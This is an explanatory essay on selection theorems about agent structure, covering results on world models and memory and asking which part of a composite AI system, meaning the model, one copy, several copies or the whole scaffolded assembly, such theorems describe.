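# Selection theorems and composite AI systems: which unit do the theorems describe?

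## One agent in the theorems, many parts in the systems

A selection theorem is a mathematical proof that anything that scores well on a certain criterion must have a certain structure. The criterion might be avoiding bets that are sure to lose, or reaching many different goals in the same environment. The structure might be a memory, a consistent set of preferences, or a world model, which in these theorems is an estimate of how likely each next state is after each action. AI safety researchers care about such results because they could help predict the structure of systems that nobody has built yet. If every sufficiently capable system must contain a world model, researchers can plan to look for it before they know anything else about the system's design.

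The theorems concern one agent with a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Many AI systems in use in 2026 don't fit that description as neatly. A product that repairs software may run several copies of one neural network at once, wrap them in control code, and give them files to write in and tools to use. Anyone who wants to apply a theorem to such a product must first decide which parts of it make up the agent.

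### The selection-theorem programme

John Wentworth proposed the name and the research programme in *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021). The programme aimed to find the "type signature" of an agent. In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of data a function accepts and returns. Wentworth divided an agent's type signature into three parts. Representation covers the agent's high-level components, such as beliefs and goals, and the data structures that could stand for them. Interfaces are the inputs and outputs that pass between those components, and between the agent and its environment. Embedding is the relation between this abstract description and the low-level system that carries it out, such as neurons or computer code.

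Natural selection, machine-learning training and commercial competition all favour what performs well. If only some type signatures perform well across a broad class of environments, the systems that survive selection should have those signatures. A theorem can contribute without mentioning a selection process, for instance by proving that every strategy lacking some feature loses to another strategy that has it. It can also cover only one aspect of agents. Wentworth expected many narrow results and hoped they would eventually merge into a few fundamental ones.

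The programme hoped to derive the agent's inputs and outputs, which Wentworth lists among the open questions, alongside whether the agent has a goal at all. But Wentworth also observed that such theorems usually assume one part of the type signature, often implicitly, and prove something about another. In his worked example, the coherence theorems (results that link good betting to consistent preferences), the assumed part is the interface. The environment specifies the bets, and the agent interacts with the environment only through them. The proof yields a utility function and a probability distribution. The later theorems about world models also assume the interface.

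In the discussion below the post, Charlie Steiner asked why a theorist can't choose whichever description suits the job, since it is sometimes handy to model people as having propositional beliefs and sometimes probabilistic ones. Wentworth answered that the chosen description may not fit the system. For example, a single best estimate with a margin of error is a convenient summary of someone's beliefs, but it misleads badly if the beliefs have two separate peaks. Another commenter, DragonGod, doubted the category of agent itself, because any physical system can be described as an agent in an environment, even a pocket calculator, for which the description adds no predictive power. DragonGod also thought that language models that have only been pretrained did not fit the traditional picture of an agent, and wanted theorems about whatever optimisation produces, agent or not.

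### Behaviour and structure

Two systems can behave alike but have very different internal structures. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, from a 2024 AI Safety Camp project, asks whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question it takes from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. A system's behaviour is agent-like if its presence steers events towards a specific outcome that they would not otherwise have reached. The post's working hypothesis is that an agent-like architecture has three parts: a world model, a planning module that finds candidate actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values used to choose among those results.

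The obvious objection to a "yes" is a giant look-up table. Such a table lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, so it can reproduce any policy's behaviour without planning. With ten possible observations per step, a table covering twenty steps needs a row for each of 10^20 full sequences. The AI Safety Camp post therefore suggests a cap on description length, which would rule out the table and leave only policies that compress the same behaviour. The hope is that these compressed policies contain the structure. (A planner may also have worked out the table's entries, in which case the structure is in the table's history.) Easy environments are a problem too. In a maze without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end, and nobody would call that rule an agent. So the class of environments has to be varied enough that such simple rules fail.

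In a later post, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth set a demanding standard for such a theorem. It should show that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Proving that the system merely acts *as if* it had them would not be enough. The search process must be a subsystem with its own interface, which takes in a problem and returns a plan, and no other information may cross the boundary. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket. Given what crosses it, the inside carries no further information about the outside. An occasional bit flip from a cosmic ray doesn't violate the definition, because it is only noise.

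Alex Flint, commenting on Wentworth's post, offered two cases that make the standard look hard to meet. The first is an algorithm that stores a plan in memory but never an overall world model. It repeatedly draws a few candidate world models, scores each by how well it fits the data, and adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that improves it under each candidate, weighted by the candidate's score. Flint argued that the algorithm arrives at the same plan as one that models the world explicitly, though it takes more computation.

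The second case is about where a world model is located. A central computer sends out simple robots, each with a fixed routine, and every day makes more of whichever robots gathered the most. The fleet improves, but no robot plans and the computer only copies winners. Flint suggested that if there is a world model, it is spread over the computer, the robots and the world. Suppose the computer now uses the robots' video to train a predictor of how any routine would turn out, and searches for routines that the predictor rates highly. The world model and planning are then plainly inside the central computer, but from outside, the main difference is that the fleet improves faster. Evidence that a fleet performs well therefore does not by itself show where the world model or planning is, and the same is true of any system with parts.

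### The basic terms

A simple example is enough to define the terms. A robot enters a T-shaped maze with a lamp at the entrance. Green means the exit is to the left and a charging point is to the right. Red means the reverse, and the two colours are equally common. The robot drives to the junction, turns once, and cannot go back.

The robot is the *agent*, and the maze with its lamp is the *environment*. The *interface* is the fixed set of inputs the agent can receive and outputs it can produce. Here the inputs are light reaching the camera, and the outputs are commands to the wheels. The two arms of the junction look identical to the camera, so a sensible turn depends on the *history*, the record of past inputs and outputs, including the colour of the lamp. The *goal* defines success, which might be reaching the exit or reaching the charging point, and these two goals require opposite turns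 after the same history. A *policy* is the rule that maps the history and the current goal to the next output.

*Regret* is the shortfall of a policy from the best achievable performance, as a fraction of that best. Write V for the policy's chance of success and V* for the highest chance that any policy with the same interface could have. Then

regret = (V* − V) / V*.

Suppose the goal is to reach the exit. A policy that always follows the lamp always succeeds, so V* is 1. A policy that follows the lamp but turns the wrong way one time in ten has a regret of 0.1. A policy that always turns left succeeds half the time, so its regret is 0.5.

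Regret depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Suppose the robot has two parts, a camera unit that turns images into short text messages and a controller that receives the messages and drives the wheels. The messages always leave out the lamp, and the controller always turns left. If the agent is the whole robot, its regret is 0.5, because a better camera unit would have passed on the lamp's colour. If the agent is only the controller, the camera unit is part of the environment. No policy can do better than 0.5 with the messages that arrive, so V* is 0.5 and the controller's regret is zero. The machine and its runs are the same in both descriptions, but a theorem that assumes low regret could apply to the controller and not to the robot.

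The formal setting doesn't help in choosing which unit to call the agent, because it takes the division between agent and environment as given. In the AI Safety Camp post, as in standard textbooks, each half of the divided system takes in the other's output, updates its own state, and produces an output in return. The post describes this arrangement as symmetrical between agent and environment.

### How engineers build an agent from parts

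In current engineering usage an "agent" is already a composite. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of systems that improve themselves, write the configuration of an agent at time t as a pair:

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), with Σ_t = (p_t, m_t, T_t, g_t).

The first element, θ, is the weights of the *model*, the trained neural network. The second, Σ, is the *scaffold* around it, which some engineers call a harness. The scaffold consists of prompts p, memory mechanisms m with rules for storing and retrieving, tools T with the means of calling them, and control logic g, which handles tasks such as scheduling and enforcing safety limits. Ren and colleagues include the scaffold because the model is stateless. Each call starts afresh from the input text, so anything that must last from one call to the next has to be stored outside the weights.

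A running agent also has a temporary execution state X, which includes its working text and half-finished plans and is typically discarded at the end of a task. The survey denotes the resulting policy by π with subscripts θ and Σ. This policy is a rule for choosing the next action given X, and it depends on both the weights and the scaffold, so changing the scaffold changes the policy even if the weights stay the same. The scaffold also determines the model's context, the actions available to it, and how the system turns its text into those actions. For this reason, Ren and colleagues place changes to the scaffold outside the standard theory of reinforcement learning, which assumes a fixed set of actions and a fixed state representation. In the maze's terms, a new tool or memory rule changes the interface through which the model acts.

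Their formula assigns one policy to the pair, which fixes the unit by definition. It has no separate term for several copies of a model working together. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) comes closer to that case. It defines an agentic system as a set of generators (language models or tools, each mapping one string to another) and a set of scaffolds that send strings to the generators and may start fresh scaffold runs on subproblems. Each run has its own isolated context and returns only its final answer to the caller. From the outside, a given scaffold acts as a single function from an input string to an output string, undefined if a necessary call never returns.

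The whole system can do more than any one of its contexts. Yang and colleagues prove that a model which can call itself in this way, with each context limited to a length proportional to S, can solve every problem that takes time exponential in S. A model working in a single unbroken context would need an exponentially longer one. Their definition describes a simpler system than most deployed ones. In it, a caller waits for its answer, and a tool always returns the same result for the same string. Copies that run side by side and write to a shared file fit the definition only if the control code includes the file's contents in the strings it sends.

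### A system that repairs software

In an invented but ordinary example, a customer reports that a hotel's booking program charges for one extra night when a stay includes 29 February. The AI system that repairs the program has a model, a control loop, a shared notes file and a tool that runs tests. It runs three *copies* of the model, one lead and two workers. Each copy is a running instance with the same weights but its own context.

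1. The control loop puts the bug report into the lead's context and calls the model. The lead's output divides the job in two.
2. The loop starts both workers, each with a fresh context that holds its own assignment and the current text of the notes file.
3. The first worker writes a test that reproduces the fault, runs it, and records in the notes that only stays including 29 February fail.
4. The second worker has found two functions that count nights. After reading the note it settles on one of them and drafts a correction.
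5. The loop runs all the tests and sends the results to the lead, which accepts the correction or assigns more work. The loop stops when the tests pass, or after twenty rounds.

The second worker sees only a sentence about the failing test, not the test itself. The lead sees the workers' reports but not their reasoning. No single context contains the complete record of what happened, though the control loop's log files might.

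The scaffold here is everything fixed around the model: the prompts for lead and workers, the loop, the connection to the test tool and the rules for the notes. The *assembly* is the whole running system, including the tool itself, the copies and whatever the notes file currently contains. The boundaries can be uncertain. The notes file belongs to the temporary state X in the survey's scheme if the loop deletes it after each repair, but becomes part of the agent's lasting memory if the loop keeps it for the next customer.

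Commercial tools follow this pattern. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of the coding tool Claude Code in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to other agents that work in parallel.

Far larger systems have the same ingredients. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The proof runs to 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean served as the test tool. Instead of a notes file, the agents used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements, to choose what to prove next. In several earlier attempts the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating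 effectively, and the effort succeeded after the switch to Prove2Me.

The copies in that run had separate contexts and sometimes disagreed. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone worked on them, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned route after another pointed out an error in it. On the fifth, three agents independently registered the same milestone within twenty-five seconds. People occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that a team of 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database produced the formal proof a second time.

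*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes a project in which people played a larger part. Over 24 days, engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents in formalising the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Whether these people belong to the agent or to its environment again depends on where we draw the boundary.

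### The candidates

The repair system contains several things that could be the agent in a theorem, each with different inputs and outputs.

| Candidate unit | Inputs | Outputs | What it carries from step to step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, on one call | The text in its context | More text | Nothing |
| One copy, over its whole run | Its assignment, the notes, results from tools | Tool calls, notes, a report | Its own context |
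| The three copies together | The bug report, results from tools | Tool calls, a proposed correction | Three separate contexts |
| The whole assembly | The bug report and the faulty program | A corrected program | All contexts, the notes file, the state of the loop |

If the lead is the unit, both workers are part of its environment, like the test tool. Current models seem to work best in roughly this arrangement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently to the extent that they can treat one another as tool calls with well-defined inputs and outputs, and that they have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. This finding concerns performance and doesn't settle whether a worker is an agent in the theorems' sense or a component of one.

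To meet a theorem's conditions, a candidate needs a fixed interface, a policy defined over that interface, and low enough regret on the goals the theorem covers. The model has the most stable identity of the four candidates but carries nothing from one call to the next. The assembly produces the result that the customer judges. Its interface stays the same when an engineer adds a tool, but its policy may change, so regret measured before the change may no longer be accurate. Perhaps observers choose the agent's boundary for their own purposes, and a theorem holds relative to that choice. Or perhaps nothing in such a system qualifies, and selection has produced useful parts but no agent. The answer may depend on the theorem.

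## What the theorems prove, and what they assume about the interface

The oldest of the theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to determine whether controlling a complex system requires building a model of it. They proved much less than the paper's famous title suggests. Later theorems prove more by making more specific assumptions about what the agent receives, what it can do and which tasks it faces.

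### The good regulator theorem

In the 1970 setting, a regulator R acts on a system S, and the outcome Z depends on both. At an airport, S covers the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, and R covers what happens in the control tower. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which an optimal regulator makes as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more spread out.

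Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the action whose outcome is more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still alternate between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this variation as needless complexity, and removing it leaves one action for each state.

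The good regulator theorem treats such a function from states to actions as a model of the system, even if the function has the same value everywhere. For example, a basin under a leaking roof stays empty in any weather if its drain is always open. The open drain is an optimal regulator and as simple as possible, so it counts as a model of the rainfall. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also criticizes the proof for giving the regulator the system's state directly as an input, since a regulator that merely copies its input to its output would then count as a model.

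Wentworth's repaired version gives the regulator its information in two rounds. For example, a flight dispatcher reads a weather report in the morning, keeps a summary M of it, and learns only at noon which flight to route. Suppose that any two different beliefs about the weather would call for different routes for at least one possible flight, and that the dispatcher routes optimally while keeping as little information as possible. Then M must correspond exactly to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the weather after reading the report. The condition on the amount of information is essential because a dispatcher who keeps the whole report performs just as well without building a model.

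### Reading a world model off a policy

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reject the 1970 theorem because of constant policies. They start from a more demanding kind of success, in which the agent can reach many different goals in one environment.

The environment is a *controlled Markov process* with a finite set of states and at least two actions. The probability P that action a in state s leads to next state s′ depends only on s and a, and does not change over time. From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other. The agent sees the state at every step. Its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

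A simple goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of simple goals, and its *depth* n is the length of the list. A composite goal consists of several sequential goals and is met by achieving any one of them. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

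An agent has *failure rate* δ up to depth n if its chance of success on each composite goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. In the terms of the maze example, its regret is at most δ on each of these goals. Unlike the conditions in the coherence theorems, this one concerns only how often the agent succeeds, not its preferences.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent, for n greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

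|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof is a procedure that obtains the estimate from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push. A tester gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm, then push the door ten times and see it open at most k times, or it can raise its right arm, then push ten times and see it open more than k times. Once the robot has raised an arm, it can't improve its odds, so a competent robot will raise the arm that goes with the more likely result.

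The door opens at most twice in ten pushes with a probability of about 0.38, and at most three times with a probability of about 0.65. An optimal robot raises its right arm for k = 0, 1 and 2 and its left arm from k = 3 upwards. The tester, who doesn't need to know anything about the door, sees the robot switch arms at three out of ten and estimates the probability that a push opens the door at 0.3.

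An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but only where the two alternatives have similar enough chances of success. Raising the left arm at k = 2 gives a 0.38 chance of success when 0.62 was available, a regret of about 0.38. A failure rate of 0.1 rules out that mistake, but a failure rate of 0.4 permits it, and the estimate could then fall to 0.2.

In the formal version, each push adds two sub-goals to the list, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The first movement adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.105 for 25 pushes (depth 51) and 0.053 for 100 pushes (depth 201), so quadrupling the pushes halves the bound.

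Depth can even make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best achievable success rate, but if it maintains that rate up to depth 2001, its policy still determines a probability of 0.5 to within 0.05. The bound is less informative about rare events. If an action goes wrong once in a thousand times, the estimate from an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 201 may be off by 0.0033, more than three times the probability. The agent could therefore behave as if the accident never happens.

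The theorem's condition covers all composite goals up to depth n, but for each transition the proof uses only a small family of them, one for each value of k. This makes the condition easier to meet. It also means that applying the theorem requires evidence about goals of this unusual either-or form, or something equivalent. Ordinary measures of usefulness, such as the share of bugs a system repairs, don't provide that evidence.

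In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that real agents are competent on all goals. They consider deterministic policies that respond only to the current state and the goal. They prove that if such a policy is not optimal, then for every failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the policy exceeds that rate. Such an agent might therefore satisfy the condition up to some depth, but not at every depth.

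Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time, using goals whose best achievable success depends on a single transition probability. An agent that does well on those goals has an accurate estimate of that probability, even if it performs badly elsewhere. Their error bound has one term that shrinks as 1/n, faster than 1/√n, and another that depends on δ and doesn't shrink with depth. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the second term is about 0.031. Their algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's estimate of a transition the tester already knows, but can't be used to learn an unknown one.

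### Immediate goals, and an experiment

World models become necessary only when goals reach beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove in their second theorem that no procedure can narrow down any transition probability from the policy of an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states right after your first action". To see why, take an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then optimal for every immediate goal, so any policy is optimal there, whatever the transition probabilities are. Someone who sees only the policy can't rule out this environment, and so can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 for a transition probability.

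In a composite system, a component may face only immediate goals while the system around it pursues long-term ones. The component may still contain a world model, but its success at immediate goals is not evidence that it does.

Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible results per action. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then recovered the transition probabilities with a simplified version of the procedure. For goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Greater depth helped little, and at depth 600 the error of the most experienced agents was still 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing about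 the error, but the average error stayed low.

These agents had learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure works. Only the theorem, not the experiment, supports the claim that an agent trained without an explicit model would come to contain one.

### Random policies and hidden states

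Language models usually sample their outputs, and no agent sees the complete state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

An agent that can act randomly can hedge on an either-or goal by tossing a coin to choose its first action. This gets it at least half the best success rate, whatever the value of k. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and the tester looks for the value of k at which the agent's more likely first action changes. The bound is somewhat looser than for deterministic agents. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 after 25 attempts and 0.08 after 100, compared with 0.105 and 0.053.

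Randomness also helps an agent that sees too little. Suppose two rooms look identical, and the way out is to turn left in the first and right in the second. An agent that has no memory and always reacts the same way to what it sees will never get out, but one that turns at random eventually will.

Cifuentes proves that the theorem for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The either-or goals have no deadline, so a blind agent that moves at random will eventually complete its attempts, and no agent can do better. It needs knowledge only for its first action, when it commits to "at most k" or "more than k". The goals refer to the true states, so the right commitment still depends on the true probabilities, and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. If everything looks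 the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the policy. A penalty for taking a long time might also undo the result.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case condition with an average one. This suits agents like those in the 20-state experiment, which fail some goals completely and do well on most. Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments also covers random policies, and it bounds the average error across all transitions. The guarantee is looser, however. With 100 attempts per goal and an average regret of 0.05, the bound is about 0.25 plus a small term that shrinks with the number of attempts. Nayebi also proves that even perfectly recovered transition probabilities don't in general determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had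 acted differently.

When the agent can't see the full state, Nayebi has it bet on the outcomes of tests. Each test consists of a fixed series of actions and an event that might follow, such as "turn left, and the exit comes into view". The agent reports whether it expects the event, the environment then carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if its report was right. The report goes through an extra output that has no effect on the world. Nayebi considers this output a harmless addition, since any agent could privately commit to a prediction before it acts. But in a system of several copies, someone has to decide whose report counts or build a way to combine the reports.

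A policy's choices on these bets show whether it treats an event as more or less likely than even, but not by how much. Nayebi constructs two environments that differ in some probabilities but have the same best bet on every test. If each bet is instead offered against a series of lotteries with known odds, the agent's choices show where the event's probability falls among those odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root mean squared error is at most 0.15.

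### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi also proves a theorem about memory, which the T-shaped maze can illustrate. Suppose the exit is now on the left with probability 0.75 after a green lamp and 0.25 after a red one. The camera image at the junction is the same in both cases.

If the robot's memory is also the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both. Say it bets that the exit is on the left. After green this is the best bet available. After red it succeeds with a probability of 0.25 when 0.75 was possible, so its regret is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 2/3. In general, a wrong bet on an event whose probability is at least γ away from one half has a regret of at least

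c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ),

and c(0.25) is 2/3. Tossing a coin only divides the loss between green and red. Averaged over the two histories, the regret is at least c(γ)/2, which here is 1/3.

In a richer environment only some histories conflict in this way. Draw two histories with the same last observation, and a test, at random. Let q be the probability that the agent's memory is the same after both histories even though the test calls for opposite bets, each by a margin of at least γ. Nayebi calls the average regret over such draws the *pair-regret*, and proves that

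pair-regret ≥ q · c(γ) / 2.

With q = 0.3 and γ = 0.25, the pair-regret is at least 0.3 × (2/3) / 2 = 0.1. An agent with lower pair-regret must confuse such histories less often. For example, if its measured pair-regret is 0.02, q is at most 0.06.

The theorem covers only the distinctions that the tests depend on. If no test involves the colour of the lamp, the robot can forget it. If the tests fall into separate groups, low regret requires the memory to preserve the distinctions that each group depends on. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. It doesn't require a separate component for each group, since one undivided memory could hold all of these distinctions.

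In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that spends a whole episode in one of several domains. The domains differ in how the agent's actions work, and the agent receives no label for the domain it is in. Suppose that in two domains every near-optimal agent passes through the same bottleneck state, but the domains require different actions there. Then a near-optimal agent's memory at the bottleneck must be distributed differently in the two domains.

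Yamin and colleagues measure the difference on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. They prove that the difference is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂. Each domain's η is the agent's shortfall from the best achievable value, divided by the value lost through a wrong action at the bottleneck, and then by the chance of reaching the bottleneck, discounted for the time it takes. If the shortfall is 0.04, the loss is 0.5 and the discounted chance is 0.8 in both domains, each η is 0.1 and the difference is at least 0.8.

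Their second theorem connects memory to world models. If the memory is enough to predict the value of each action for a rich set of one-step probe goals, then some decoder can approximately recover the local transition probabilities from it. This is weaker as a selection theorem because it assumes a property of the memory instead of deriving it from performance.

The accompanying experiment uses a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is at the upper or lower end of the fork, and in one of the two domains the commands for up and down are swapped. An agent that guesses at the fork and sticks to its guess succeeds half the time. A network without memory succeeded in 19% of trials, because it often failed to commit to a direction at the fork before time ran out. The same network reached 88% when given the last three steps as input. Two recurrent networks, which carry an internal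 state from step to step, reached 75% and 78%.

Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify the domain from each agent's internal activity. When an agent first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% for the network without. These results illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because no agent in this grid can be as close to optimal in both domains as the theorem requires. Nothing in the corridor indicates the domain, so an agent's memory cannot differ between the domains when it first reaches the fork.

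### Where the information sits

None of these results shows where in the system the information is stored. To recover a world model, a tester gives the policy a history and a goal and records the action it returns. A planner and a look-up table with the same policy therefore yield the same estimate. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not whether the agent uses one to plan.

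They add that a sufficiently capable agent must also encode the world model in its activations (the internal signals of its network), because the policy is a function of the activations. This is right for a single network, but an assembly's policy is a function of the network's activations together with the control code, the notes file and the replies from tools. The world model could be in any of these, or only in their combination.

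The memory theorems are no more specific about location. In Nayebi's theorem, a memory is any summary of the history that is enough to determine how the policy behaves, wherever the machine stores it. The network with the three-step window, for example, carried nothing from one step to the next. The program around it kept the last three steps and supplied them again each time, much as a scaffold does for a language model. The network and the program together had the memory the task required, but the network alone did not.

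The choice of interface affects what a unit has to know. Suppose the robot at the sticky door has a simple controller that gets all its figures from a remote computer. If the agent includes the computer, consulting it is an internal step, and the robot can look up the door's probability before it raises an arm. If the agent is the controller alone, sending a query is an action. The either-or goal requires the first action to be raising an arm, so a controller that sends a query first fails. To meet the theorem's condition, the controller would have to encode the door's probability itself.

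A narrow boundary also means the agent can observe less of the world. If the agent is the lead copy in the system that repairs the hotel's booking program, the workers' contexts are hidden from it, so the theorems that assume full observation don't apply. Widening the boundary to the whole assembly puts those contexts inside the agent. But the copies work in parallel, so someone then has to define how their separate records and outputs form a single history and a single stream of actions.

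Some assumptions can fail wherever the boundary is drawn. If the system issues refunds to guests, it can't take them back, so it can't reach every state from every other state. Other programmers may also change the code during the repair, so the same action may no longer have the same effects. A test environment that engineers can reset would avoid both problems.

| Theorem | History and actions | Stationary environment | Every state reachable | Observation | Conclusion concerns |
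|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby, good regulator | One action for each state of the system; no history needed | Yes, or changing slowly | Not assumed | Full | The policy |
| Wentworth, repaired version | Two rounds of input, one action | Yes | Not assumed | Partial | A memory between the rounds |
| Richens and colleagues, main theorem | One history, one action stream | Yes | Yes | Full | The policy |
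| Lu and colleagues, single transitions | One history, one action stream | Yes | Yes | Full | The policy |
| Cifuentes, hidden states | One history of observations, one action stream | Yes | Yes | Partial, but goals refer to true states | The policy |
| Nayebi, average regret | One history, one action stream | Yes | Yes | Full | The policy |
| Nayebi, memory | One history of observations, one action stream plus a report | Yes | Not assumed | Partial | A memory, wherever stored |
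| Yamin and colleagues, hidden domains | One history, one action stream | Yes within an episode | Only the bottleneck | State visible, domain hidden | A memory, wherever stored |

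## The view that the model alone is the unit

On this view, the agent is the model, and the notes file, the test tool, the control loop and the other copies of the model belong to its environment. Training repeatedly adjusts a language model's weights so that its outputs score better. If selection theorems describe what survives such a process, the weights are the natural place to look for the structure the theorems predict. The weights also stay the same while everything around them changes. The three copies in the system that repairs the hotel's booking program share one set of weights, and a copy in another product, with different tools and a different notes file, would have the same weights.

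The theorems allow the model alone to be the unit. They require inputs, outputs and a policy, and a model with frozen weights has all three, since it turns any text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Developers also select and sometimes train scaffolds, but the weights usually carry over from one product to the next. Similarly, when an accountant moves to another firm, she gets new software and new colleagues, but we still consider her the same accountant.

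### Models as organisms

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) develops this view by treating language models as evolving organisms. The organism is a whole trained model with frozen weights. Its descendants are the models that developers make from it, for instance by fine-tuning it or training a new model to imitate it. Changes to the architecture or the training data act as mutations. Training within a single run counts as development because it changes one organism without producing another. Selection takes place when developers build on some models and abandon others.

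The comparison holds only if descendants inherit much of their structure, lineages differ in what they distinguish about the world, and developers are more likely to build on models that perform well. The performance must also be that of the whole trained model. But a company may keep a model because its coding product sells well, which depends partly on the scaffold. Dalla Riva's mathematics can still apply if all models compete under the same procedure for producing answers, but companies often build different scaffolds around their models. According to the paper, its evolutionary assumptions are more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets.

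The main formal result is about a single model and doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. It concerns which world states, out of a finite set of ways the world might be, a model must tell apart to predict text as well as possible.

Suppose that half the calendar programs in a training set start the week on Sunday and half on Monday, and that the top of each file shows which. At a certain point in the code, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.9 in the Sunday programs and 0.1 in the Monday programs, and otherwise it is 1. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of program can reach an average loss of 0.469 bits at that point, the minimum for any predictor. A model that merges them can do no better than give each symbol a probability of one half, which raises the loss by 0.531 bits, to 1 bit.

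In general, let W be the world state, C the context, Y the next token (the next piece of text) and p(W) the code that the model assigns to the state. The lowest loss available with the encoding p is

L*(p) = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, p(W)).

The entropy H is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model had the exact state. The mutual information I is how much the exact state would add to a prediction made from the model's code alone. Dalla Riva proves that I is zero exactly when the encoding merges only states that lead to the same predictions in almost every training context. A model with the lowest possible loss must therefore give different codes to any states that its training data separate.

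It doesn't need to keep any others apart, and it may lose distinctions that rarely matter. If only one training context in a hundred depends on the first day of the week, merging the two kinds of program loses about 0.005 bits on average. Even a slight preference for simpler encodings would then favour merging them. Whether ordinary training has a strong enough preference of this kind is an open question.

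This theorem suits a boundary drawn around the model alone very well, because its interface is the same as a language model's and it doesn't need an environment that returns to earlier states. But its conclusion is weaker than that of Richens and colleagues. In their theorem, a world model is an estimate of what each action would do in each state, and a model may distinguish two states without having such an estimate. This theorem also describes the best possible predictor, which an actual training run may not produce.

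Dalla Riva also tested selection between models, using small networks trained on Lisp, a programming language full of brackets. The training recipes differed in how much of the code kept its brackets. When none of it did, the trained model predicted real code no better than code with shuffled brackets, with a difference in loss of −0.002. The difference rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept its brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did. Recipes whose models scored better then produced more offspring, and over 25 generations the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. The population was designed to meet the conditions for evolution, so the experiment shows that selection among models can favour those that distinguish real code from code with shuffled brackets, but not that the market does.

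### What prompts can't add

A model with frozen weights is a single fixed function of its input text. Dalla Riva infers that if the model responds identically to the evidence for two world states in every possible context, no prompt from a scaffold can make it tell them apart. Written reasoning can help a model use a distinction it already makes, but can't create a new one. The argument fails if developers adapt the weights separately for each task, because the model then no longer has one encoding for all tasks.

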